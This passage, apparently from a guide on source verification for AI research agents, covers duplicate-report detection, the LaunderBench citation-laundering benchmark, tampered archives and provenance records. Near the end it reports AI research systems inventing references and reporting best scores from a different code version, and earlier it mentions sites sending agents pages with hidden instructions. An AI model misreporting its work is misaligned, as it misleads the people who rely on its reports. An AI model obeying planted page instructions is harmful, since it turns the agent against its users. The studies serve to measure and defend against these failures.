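Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Allowing for the bookstores' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, and allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%. Allowing for both, and adding a rule for similar spellings, raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores got 58% right, so being widely copied was no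 sign of accuracy.

An agent usually can't run this calculation properly because it has perhaps ten pages about a trial, whereas Dong and colleagues had 24,364 listings. But it can check whether several pages share the same odd mistake.

### Tracing where a claim came from

Pages often give more direct signs of copying:

- Links, credit lines and reference lists may name the source outright.
- Publication dates show which of two pages could have copied the other, if the dates are honest.
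- Long passages of identical wording almost always have a common origin.

Different publishers' names are a poor sign of independence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, using MinHash sketches. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many articles' partners were outside the sample. They classified 150 of the linked pairs with help from an AI model:

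| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both used the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both belonged to the same owner | 40 |
| One had licensed the article or column | 22 |
| Both reproduced a press release | 8 |
| One had republished the other | 1 |
| False match, such as two login pages | 27 |

This kind of detection fails when an article is reworded. When the researchers edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency copy, by removing the credit and cutting the end, the software still matched 92% of them to the originals. When a language model reworded the same articles, the software matched none of them. It also failed to match rewrites by two other models.

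Metales and colleagues then checked for new names. An independent report of an event usually mentions people or places that an earlier report doesn't, while a model's rewrite adds hardly any. This check separated the rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it caught only 17% of the articles that reporters had based on a shared source. New names are therefore weak evidence that a report is independent.

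An agent can combine these signs as follows:

1. State the claim exactly, and decide whether it is about what a document contains or about the world.
2. Follow each page's links and credits back to whoever produced the evidence, or until the trail ends.
3. Group the pages that lead to the same origin.
4. Put pages with no visible origin in one group if they share an unusual error or phrase.
5. Count the groups instead of the pages, and judge each group by the quality of its origin.

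*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar test to grade search agents. It calls the original source of a page's evidence the page's "evidence root". Reposts of one press release share a root, while separate interviews, experiments or datasets each have their own. An article reporting that "multiple outlets" have confirmed something has no root of its own. An agent passes only if its sources have at least two distinct roots.

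In the invented trial, two of the five websites link to the mirror's PDF, and a third credits one of those two. The other two name no source, but they also give the figure 0.67, which appears in no official document, so the agent should put all five in one group.

### Repetition and source preferences in language models

Tracing reports to their origins takes effort, and a model that skips it may be persuaded by repetition alone. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. Without a supporting report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how often they accepted the claims with reports attached.

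| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Three identical reports greatly changed the answers of the two small models, which ignored the note. The share of claims Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but different wording raised it to 100%. With the note, Gemini accepted no claims, although it had accepted most claims based on a single report. It overcorrected partly because it had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that had the note.

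Other work also suggests that paraphrases are more dangerous than exact copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. Naphade's *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested models on 1,635 controversial questions with 15,058 documents and found that paraphrases of one argument could persuade a model more than independent arguments. Models also favoured the evidence they saw first.

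Models also favour some types of source over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organisations, and varied the source named for each. The models tended to favour claims attributed to government agencies over those attributed to newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

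Repetition overrode this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice and a government agency's version once, all 13 models favoured the repeated version, even though it came from the same user both times. When the researchers instead showed the social media version once and named two users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's version. The repeated text therefore swayed the models more than the additional supporter did.

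Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with an instruction about credibility cut the effect in one small model by up to 79.2%. The models were all from 2024 and 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current agents may do better.

AI models can choose a worse search result because they prefer the website it comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly works. They compared pairs of results in which only one met a requirement. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model picked the worse one 68% of the time, counting only cases where it chose exactly one of the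 two. When the sites were reversed, it picked the worse one 2% of the time.

Changing only the site's name on a result changed how often the models selected it, so a forger may gain something by imitating a favoured site. The same weakness appears in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, where models gave evidence different weight depending on its claimed source, even though nothing authenticated that source.

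Removing copies before the model sees them works better than asking it to ignore them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, used their two detectors to group the articles, and showed the model one article per group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites, and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, a small drop compared with 10 points for Llama 3.2.

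### LaunderBench

Agents usually see several pages that cite one another and have to work out whether the pages are independent. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests this with 100 scenarios about fictional subjects, which no model could know about from training. In one, several pages state that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but they all depend on an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. In others, the claim comes from a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, a content-farm article or a piece of satire.

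Each scenario has five pages with visible citations between them. The pages may form a single chain, all cite the origin directly, or form two chains that look separate but lead to the same source. A model fails if it presents the claim as established, a mistake that Jiao and colleagues call citation laundering.

A model that doubted everything would never fail, so the researchers also wrote 96 matched controls in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim and the model should accept it. Another model classified the answers, and its classifications matched those of stronger models on about 98% of a large sample.

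The "Weak origin" column of the table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a claim, and the "Controls" column shows how often it rightly accepted one. The last two columns are from a separate test that changed only the citations.

| Model | Weak origin | Controls | Citations only: one origin | Citations only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
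| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models accepted 29% to 96% of the weak claims, while five accepted 5% or fewer and still accepted most of the controls. The six models that failed most explicitly cited agreement between several sources in 79% of their wrong answers.

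The main test doesn't show whether the five successful models followed the citations or just responded to how unreliable the original page sounded. For the citations-only test, Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed two citations, so that the five pages rested on either one origin or two. A model that follows citations should accept the claim more readily when there are two origins.

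Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively. Claude Haiku and Sonnet accepted most of the claims with a single origin, so their good results in the main test came from the wording of the weak page. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. When the original pages described their figure as a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims, whether there was one origin or two.

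A model that relies on wording can be misled when the original page is missing from its search results. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini accepted none of the claims when every page kept the original's warning, but accepted 23 when it saw only confident pages that had dropped the warning. Claude Haiku accepted none in the first case and five in the second.

#### Passing on the verdict

Some models could trace a claim correctly but didn't use the result. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims when the researchers gave it a complete map of the citations. When they gave it the conclusion, for example that the evidence was hearsay, it accepted none. In the planted-document experiments, models similarly recognised false documents when asked but relied on them when writing a report.

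The loss is worst when one model reads the sources and another writes the answer, as in many research agents. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios. When it answered using only its own written briefing, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its verdict to the briefing reduced this to 3.

Jiao and colleagues then had Claude Opus judge each scenario once and pass a briefing with an explicit verdict to four cheaper OpenAI models. Those models accepted all 384 well-supported claims and none of the 400 weak ones. Stating the verdict in a fixed English sentence worked as well as putting it in a structured data field.

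The cheaper models followed the first model's verdict, so they repeated its mistakes. When the first model was a less capable judge, they accepted 159 of the 164 weak claims it had wrongly marked as independent. Nine of the models tested gave correct verdicts on every scenario and control, including inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

#### Limits and newer models

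The pages are fictional, and each one lists the pages it cites. Real pages often don't, and Jiao and colleagues did not test missing citations. An agent on the web first has to work out which pages copied which, so its results will probably be worse. The percentages also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. When two other models wrote them, the average failure rate of the five weaker commercial models (the four GPT-4 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash) fell from 67% to 31% with one and 39% with the other, although every commercial model stayed in the same group, weak or strong.

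The researchers found a similar outcome in a small test of 20 real, documented cases of circular reporting, such as the story that a man named Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only the pages that repeated each claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Claude Opus presented one. Opus had an unfair advantage because it recalled some of the debunkings from its training. In six cases, the Wikipedia article that had started the claim later cited pages that had copied it.

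Jiao and colleagues ran the models in June and July 2026. They also tested a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer Google model. It accepted none of the weak claims and all the controls. In the citations-only test, it accepted 18% of the claims with one origin and 99% of those with two.

The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models came out too late to be tested in LaunderBench, but Shao and colleagues tested several of them on a related problem. They described to each model two sources with three reports each, stated how dependent the reports were, and asked for the probability that a claim was true. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability without help.

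An instruction to count each source only once made both models less accurate. They followed it precisely and threw away useful evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction helped when the reports were pure copies and hurt when they were independent. An agent's developers should therefore tell it to merge copies, not everything from the same publisher.

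These results show that the newest models can reason well about dependence once they have information about it, but not whether they would detect it in an ordinary set of search results.

### Where cross-checking fails

A new finding often has only one source. In the week the invented trial appears, there may be a press release, a dozen news stories and a conference abstract, all based on the same investigators' work. They can help confirm that the reported hazard ratio is 0.97, but they can't confirm that the drug has little effect. The lack of a second source isn't a reason to doubt the trial, since nobody has had time to run another one. The agent should attribute the result to the trial and mention that no independent trial has tested it.

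Agreement among several agents doesn't mean that several sources agree. A developer might have three agents research the same question and accept the majority's answer, but if all three read the mirror's PDF, they will all report 0.67. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

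The hardest case is when a single party plants several pages. A language model can give each page its own wording, author and invented details, so no page has to be copied from another or link to a common origin. Metales and colleagues describe this kind of collusion as an unsolved problem.

Dong and colleagues simulated how many colluding sources it would take to defeat their method. The simulation also included 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. When the colluders copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't make the method accept one false value. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, and four were enough when they copied 80% of their other values and their shared data were accurate except for the false value.

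Those four could change only one value, while the same kind of colluders needed more than 700 sources to falsify five values at once. The method is therefore weakest against a forger who wants to change one hazard ratio, because a few otherwise accurate websites give it almost no shared errors to detect. The agent's best protection is a source the forger can't change, such as the journal's own article or the trial's entry in a public registry.

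## When an archive or an official copy has been altered

Most checks so far compare a copy with a trusted reference, such as a publisher's page or a snapshot in a web archive. But whoever controls the reference can change it. In 2026 Wikipedia editors found that the operator of a major web archive had altered some of its snapshots, and in 2025 two researchers found unannounced changes to datasets on US government sites. In both cases, part of the evidence came from copies that someone else controlled.

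### Changed snapshots at archive.today

Archive.today saves a copy of a web page when a user asks for one. Its operator is anonymous and has no connection with the Internet Archive, the non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine. By 2021 the site had saved about 500 million pages, including the full text of many paywalled articles. AI tools also use these copies. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT retrieved a complete article from *The Economist* through archive.today.

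The trouble began with a 2023 post on Jani Patokallio's blog, Gyrovague, about who runs archive.today. In January 2026, archive.today added code to the page where visitors prove they are human. The code made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the blog. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which tries to overwhelm a site with traffic. On February 7, English Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about what to do with their links to the archive.

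Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, that evidence of altered snapshots emerged on February 18. In a snapshot of someone else's blog post, archive.today's operator had replaced "Nora", an alias the operator used, with Patokallio's name. Tom's Hardware explained that this made it look as if Patokallio had written comments there.

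The operator soon changed the name back, so an agent that opened the snapshot later would have seen nothing wrong. An agent that opened it while it was altered would have attributed the comments to the wrong man. The evidence survived because an editor posted links to archived copies of the altered snapshots.

On February 20 the editors decided to deprecate archive.today, which meant adding no new links and replacing the old ones. The old links numbered more than 695,000, on about 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that 15% were irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000 links.

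Authenticity was only part of the reason for the decision. Patokallio, who is a party to the dispute, writes in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* that the editors were already leaning towards removal because of the DDoS attack, and that the altered snapshots settled the matter. Some editors had suggested copying archive.today's pages to Wikipedia without their scripts, which would have protected readers' browsers but also copied any false text.

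### Whether the rest of the archive is reliable

Some editors thought the reaction went too far. One argued in the comments on Mitchsavl's article that only one case of tampering was known, and that its circumstances were unusual. A Tom's Hardware reader trusted 99.999999% of the archive's pages to be authentic, which would leave about five altered pages in 500 million.

Five may be too low, since nobody has published a count and Patokallio describes a "series" of altered articles. But the objection is probably right about most of the archive, because the known changes all concern the operator's own feud, and an operator has no obvious reason to rewrite an old weather report.

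An agent can't conclude from a low average rate of tampering that a particular snapshot is faithful. The operator is most likely to alter pages in which they have a personal interest. Outsiders can't list those pages because the operator is anonymous, and they have no independent record of hashes to check the snapshots against. Mitchsavl adds that someone willing to alter a few pages by hand could alter many with an automated tool.

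An archive.today snapshot is therefore very weak evidence by itself if the page is about web archives or their critics. It is reasonable evidence for an unrelated page, but an agent should still look for a second copy. Even a doubtful snapshot can provide a title, author or date that helps the agent find the source elsewhere.

After Archive.today interfered with visitors from Wikipedia in June, an anonymous user threatened to delete every archived page that Wikipedia linked to. On June 15 the ban expanded to all projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, but the archive remained online.

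Wikimedia had no replacement by late August, according to *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia* (Legoktm, 2026). Legoktm proposes that editors capture pages in their own browsers and upload them under their Wikipedia accounts. If someone falsified a capture, other editors could trace it to that person's account.

Legoktm would also like cryptographic proof that a capture matches what the site sent. An ordinary secure connection doesn't provide this because the browser and the site share the secret keys that protect the data in transit. The person who made the capture could use those keys to forge a record of what the site sent.

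Independent copies of news articles are also becoming scarcer. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism, had counted more than 340 local US news sites that limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories. Large publishers had started doing this because they feared AI companies would take training data from the archive. If one of these sites rewrites an article, there may be no outside copy to reveal the change.

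### Unannounced changes to US health data

The Internet Archive has provided some of the best evidence of earlier wording in official datasets. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) used the archive to look for changes to health datasets on US government sites. The study covered January 20 to March 25, 2025, according to Collins in *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January*.

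The researchers excluded duplicates, datasets that agencies routinely update at least once a month, and datasets with no archived copy, leaving 232 datasets. They found an earlier copy of each, usually in the Wayback Machine. According to Free Government Information, they then used a word processor's comparison feature to highlight every difference in wording, and checked the dataset's public change log to see whether the agency had declared the changes.

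Freilich and Kesselheim found substantial alterations in 114 of the 232 datasets, or 49%. In 106 of these, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Four others had "non-medical factors" in place of "social determinants of health". Only 15 of the 114 logged or otherwise indicated the change. The other 99, or 43% of the whole sample, did not.

One altered dataset was a Department of Veterans Affairs file on how many veterans used its health services in the 2021 fiscal year. According to PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*, the file had not been changed for more than two years. On March 5, 2025, the department changed "Gender" to "Sex" in the title, the description and a column heading. The site updated the file's modification date, but the change log still read "No changes have been archived yet."

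The agencies didn't explain the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest the agencies could be complying with a presidential directive to remove messages promoting "gender ideology". Kesselheim told Euronews (2025) that the edits "might be politically motivated". The missing notices are a problem whatever the motive, because a researcher who downloads the file today can't tell that its labels have changed.

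An agent that relies on the new label could misdescribe the data, because asking people their gender doesn't measure exactly the same thing as asking their sex. But the older label isn't necessarily more accurate, since some agencies may have used "gender" loosely for sex recorded at birth. The archived copy shows only what the earlier label was. To find out what the agency measured, the agent would need the original questionnaire or the instructions for recording the data.

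The study compared words, not numbers, so it can't show whether any numbers were altered. Its 49% figure also can't be applied to all government data, because the researchers studied only health datasets and had to leave out those without an archived copy.

Agencies also removed data altogether. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down 203 of its 1,519 online datasets (13%) between January 21 and February 11, 2025. A dataset on deaths from heart disease disappeared on January 31 and returned on February 10 with "gender" changed to "sex". An agent that found the restored file might easily mistake it for the original.

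*Disappearing Federal Data*, a review by the health policy organisation KFF of datasets available as of August 2025, found that agencies had deleted whole variables, mostly on race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity. Deleting a variable does more damage than renaming it, because nobody can reconstruct the deleted values from the official file.

An agent should still use the official copy to find out what an agency publishes now. A reliable snapshot from 2024 is better evidence of what the agency published that year than the current page is.

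### How data-rescue projects protect their copies

Libraries and volunteers have saved many government datasets in case agencies remove or change them. For example, Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, explores the metadata of 1,257 CDC datasets that people archived before the removals. A saved copy is more useful if outsiders can check that nobody has altered it since.

Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab built such checks into its archive of data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. The lab released the archive in February 2025, with more than 311,000 datasets. Its software uses BagIt, a packaging format that many libraries use, and adds signatures and timestamps:

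1. The software downloads the files and records where and when it got them.
2. It computes a hash of every data file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It hashes the manifest and the package's other descriptive files, and puts those hashes in a second, shorter list.
4. The lab signs the second list, and an independent service adds a timestamp.

With this chain, nobody without the lab's secret key can change a dataset and still have the package pass every check. The same kind of chain protects software packages on untrusted mirrors.

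Suppose an agent finds a signed package of the veterans' file with a timestamp from February 10, 2025, and all the checks pass. The file existed by that date, so nobody could have made it in response to the change on March 5. The signature also shows that the lab vouched for the file, but not that the department ever published it, because a dishonest rescuer could alter a file before signing it. A matching copy from a second rescuer, who downloaded the file separately, would make such tampering much less likely.

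Many other rescued files have no signature. The Internet Archive computes MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for files that people upload to its collections. These hashes can reveal later damage but not a change made before the upload.

### Comparing snapshots from different archives

When an agent suspects that someone has changed a page, it can work through these steps:

1. Collect snapshots from archives under separate control, with dates before and after the suspected change. A service that searched many archives at once, Memento Time Travel, closed in 2025, so the agent may have to search each archive separately.
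2. Check that each archive captured the original page. The Wayback Machine can save an archive.today snapshot like any other web page, and the result is a copy of archive.today's version, not an independent record.
3. Compare the wording and figures instead of the hashes. Archives rewrite links and add banners, so two faithful snapshots almost never match byte for byte.
4. Find the last snapshot with the old text and the first with the new, and compare their dates with the page's stated history.
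5. Give more weight to a copy that someone hashed or timestamped before the dispute began.
6. Look for a correction notice or log entry that explains the change.

Comparing dates can expose a problem even without an archived copy. An agent could have noticed from the official page alone that the veterans' file had a modification date in March 2025 but an empty change log.

The fifth step matters because people have more reason to produce false copies once a dispute has started. The archive itself sets the capture date on a snapshot, so a dishonest operator could change the date along with the text. A timestamp from an independent service, or an entry in a public log of hashes, prevents the operator from backdating a new version.

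Suppose the journal's web page for the invented trial now gives a hazard ratio of 0.92, with a consistent interval of 0.83 to 1.01. Two archives have snapshots from March and April that give 0.97, and a July snapshot gives 0.92, so the journal changed the figure between April and July. If it published a correction in June because the investigators had recounted the deaths, the agent should use 0.92.

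If the agent finds no notice, the journal may have corrected an error without announcing it, or someone may have broken into its site. The agent can't tell from the snapshots which figure is right, so it should give both with their dates and mention that it found no explanation for the change.

Snapshots can also differ by accident. An archive may save a page in March and its chart in July, then display them together as one snapshot. A missing snapshot is weak evidence of tampering, because the Internet Archive removes pages from the Wayback Machine when site owners ask.

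### Pages that differ by reader

A website can send different content to different readers at the same address. This is usually harmless. A news site shows the full article only to subscribers, and many sites adjust the language or prices to the visitor's country.

According to Gyrovague, around June 11, 2026, Archive.today began redirecting people who clicked on its links in Wikipedia to the website of the *Tehran Times*. Wikipedia responded by hiding from the archive that visitors had come from Wikipedia. An agent that opened the same address directly would presumably have seen the snapshot as usual, so it could have reported that a citation worked when Wikipedia's readers couldn't use it.

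A site can also send AI agents a different page from the one it shows people. In 2025 the security researcher Shaked Zychlinski described an attack in which a malicious site recognises an agent and sends it a page with hidden instructions. A site could use the same method to give agents a false figure. A user who opened the agent's citation would see a different figure and probably conclude that the agent had misread the page.

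Fetching the page a second way can reveal whether the agent's copy has been altered. The agent could use another retrieval service, look for a recent snapshot in a web archive, or ask the user to open the page and check the sentence it wants to cite. If the agent receives 0.67 and the user sees 0.97, the agent shouldn't rely on its own copy. If the site blocks automated readers, the agent shouldn't pose as a person to get past the block, since the user can check the page without breaking the site's rules.

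The second route has to differ from the first in a way that could change what the site serves. If an agent uses two retrieval services, the site may detect that both are automated and send them the same false page. A web archive's crawler is also automated, so its snapshot may not show what people saw. Legoktm's proposal would avoid this by saving pages from editors' own browsers.

When two routes return different text, one service may have returned an old stored copy, as Chen and colleagues found with several AI companies' search tools, so the difference doesn't prove that the site is deceiving anyone. The agent should repeat both requests close together and compare only the passage it needs, since advertisements and lists of related articles change constantly.

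## Deciding what to rely on and recording the checks

An agent may read 40 documents for a report whose conclusions depend on three or four of them. It should run the quick checks on everything it intends to cite and save the slower ones for those three or four. It should also record what it checked, so that a reader can trace each claim to a particular file.

### The order of the checks

For every document it may cite, the agent should:

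1. Identify the work and look up its status. These lookups are free, and a retraction settles the matter before the agent has spent anything on the copy.
2. Fetch the official copy, if it is within reach, and read that instead.
3. If it isn't, compare the file with a registered hash or check the publisher's signature, where either exists.
4. Test the figures it wants to cite against each other, for example by checking that a hazard ratio lies inside its own interval.

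For a document that carries a conclusion, it should also:

5. Render the pages with the cited figures as images and compare them with the extracted text.
6. Find a second copy and compare the two texts, if it couldn't get the official one.
7. Trace other sources for the claim to their origins, and look for independent evidence.
8. Repeat the status lookup just before finishing.

An agent that has the official copy can skip steps 3 and 6, but not step 5, because text extraction can garble a perfect file.

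To find out whether a conclusion depends on a document, the agent can remove the document from its notes and see whether the conclusion still follows. It can only do this once it has a draft, so the checks that take the most work come late. Sources that the agent adds at the last minute need checking too, since false documents introduced late had the most effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

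### What to do with each result

| Work and status | Copy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, no notice | Official | Use |
| Identified, no notice | Unofficial, but matches a trusted hash or has the publisher's valid signature | Use |
| Identified, no notice | Unofficial and unconfirmed, official copy within reach | Replace |
| Identified, no notice | Unofficial, official copy out of reach, key figures agree with the official abstract | Use with a stated doubt |
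| Identified, no notice | Two unofficial copies disagree about the figure, and nothing official settles it | Drop the figure, or give both if the disagreement matters |
| Identified, no notice | Official page has changed without explanation | Give both versions with their dates |
| Corrected | Predates a correction that affects the claim | Replace |
| Expression of concern | Any | Use with a stated doubt |
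| Retracted | Any, even a perfect match | Drop as evidence |
| Status lookup failed | Any | Try again, then use with a stated doubt |
| No record, though one should exist | Any | Drop |
| No record, and none expected (a thesis, for example) | Unconfirmed by the issuing organisation | Use with a stated doubt for background, drop if it carries a conclusion |

If more than one row applies, the agent should follow the most cautious one. Any doubt it states has to be specific, such as "from an unofficial copy, because the journal's version is behind a paywall", because a general warning that sources may contain errors doesn't help the reader. If a conclusion depends on a doubtful source, the agent should state the same doubt with the conclusion.

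The model that writes the report needs the decision in plain words along with the text, because the weaker models in LaunderBench used a verdict only when someone stated it for them.

### Why a flag should not mean rejection

Nobody knows what share of the copies that agents read is altered. If it is 1%, and alterations are independent, the chance that a report that uses 40 documents includes at least one altered copy is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

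Now suppose a check misses 5% of altered copies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 1% of copies are altered, the chance that a given document is altered and undetected is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. For a report that relies on 40 documents, the chance of at least one undetected altered copy is 1 − 0.9995⁴⁰, or about 2%.

The flags themselves are mostly wrong. Of 10,000 copies, 100 are altered and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound copies. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. The balance depends heavily on the assumed rate (all the figures in the table are illustrative):

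| Share of copies altered | Report has at least one | At least one slips past the check | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 33% | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 18% | 68% |

At an alteration rate of 1%, the check flags between two and three documents per report. An agent that rejected them all would lose about two sound sources per report and remove an altered one in only about a third of its reports. It should instead fetch the official copy of each flagged document to see which ones were altered, which takes two or three extra downloads rather than 40.

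If the official copy is unavailable, a second check can help. If that check has the same error rates and also flags the copy, the odds of alteration are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, which raises the chance from 16% to 78%. This holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. Two checks that use text from the same faulty extraction tool would often be wrong together.

The average rate may also understate the risk for documents that a conclusion depends on, since forgers would target main results. This is another reason to use the more demanding checks on those documents.

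### The provenance record

A provenance record is the agent's own note of which copy it read, where the copy came from and which checks it passed. For the invented trial, the agent would keep one entry for the official file and one for the mirror's:

| Field | File used | File replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The article's DOI | The same DOI, from the first page |
| Version | Version of record | Presented as the version of record |
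| Address | PDF on the journal's site | PDF on the mirror |
| How found | Followed the DOI | Searched for the drug's name |
| Time fetched | 3 December 2026, 10:16 UTC | 3 December 2026, 10:14 UTC |
| SHA-256 hash | 7c1e…a40b | e290…5f13 |
| Identity check | Passed: title, authors, journal and year match Crossref, and the publisher owns the DOI prefix and the site | Passed for the work, but the site is not the publisher's |
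| Status check | No notices at 10:15 or 11:02 | Same |
| Registered hash | None available | None available |
| Signature | None | None |
| Figures | Consistent | Failed: 0.67 is outside its own interval |
| Text comparison | Not needed | One difference from the official copy, 0.67 against 0.97 |
| Decision | Use | Replace |
| Claims that rest on it | "Hazard ratio 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07)", from the results section | None |

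The real record would include all 64 characters of each hash. It should also mark any check the agent did not run or could not complete.

The entry for the rejected file is worth keeping. If the mirror turns out to have altered other papers, a developer can search for every report that used a file from it. If the journal retracts the article, the developer can use the DOI to find each claim that needs changing. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the agent read, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the agent should also keep the file or the quoted passage where copyright allows.

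The software that downloads the files should write the record, because the language model could invent an entry or forget one. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, takes the record "out of the agent's hands entirely". The assistant keeps SHA-256 fingerprints of files in a hash-chained notebook, where each entry includes the hash of the one before. Anyone who changes an old entry therefore has to recompute all the later ones. Somebody who controls the whole notebook could still do this undetected, unless an outsider has a copy of the latest hash. When the recorder reaches one of its limits, it marks the affected step so the gap is visible.

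### Records that link claims to evidence

Several existing formats cover parts of this record. W3C PROV, a general standard from the web's standards body, describes how data came about. Its three core classes, according to *PROV-AGENT* (2025), are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). The trial's PDF would be an entity, the download an activity and the fetching program an agent. PROV handles a file's history well, but according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it does not directly express that a source supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on what the two texts mean.

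Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a record that does include these relations. They represent a report as a graph. Each source has an identifier, a DOI or web address, an excerpt and a timestamp. Links run from sources through reasoning steps to claims, and each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". A supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1, for how fully the evidence implies the claim. The proposal then measures four things:

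- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim, meaning that the strength exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

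The paper is a proposal, and it illustrates its scores with a constructed example rather than measurements of a real agent. In the example, a report makes three claims from four sources. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 0.33. One of four citations holds up, so soundness is 0.25. The report mentions neither of two contradictions, so transparency is 0.

These measures would not catch an altered copy. A report that gave the trial's hazard ratio as 0.67 and cited the mirror's PDF would get full marks for coverage and soundness, because the cited file does give 0.67. Its transparency score would drop only if the agent had also retrieved a source that gives 0.97. Recording the file's hash and the check results with each source would address this.

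In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) tried a similar idea, which they call Chain-of-Evidence, on systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Every claim must trace to a source. A citation must trace to a work in a scholarly database, a number to a recorded output, a description of a method to the code, and a conclusion to the claims it follows from. They audited 15 papers from each of five systems, including their own. They checked references by searching Semantic Scholar, arXiv, OpenAlex and Crossref by identifier and title, and used a language model to compare near-matches. They checked scores by running each system's code again.

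| System | References to works that don't exist | Papers whose score matched a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 |

The two systems with the most invented references relied on the model's memory for them, while the two with none took them from database lookups. AutoResearchClaw's three were the same mistake repeated. A hand-made reading list that came with the software gave a real paper the wrong title, and the system copied it into three papers. Good references did not guarantee good numbers, though. AI Scientist-v2 invented no references but sometimes reported its best score from a different version of the code. (Google built both the winning system and the audit, but human reviewers confirmed the flagged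 references and scores.)

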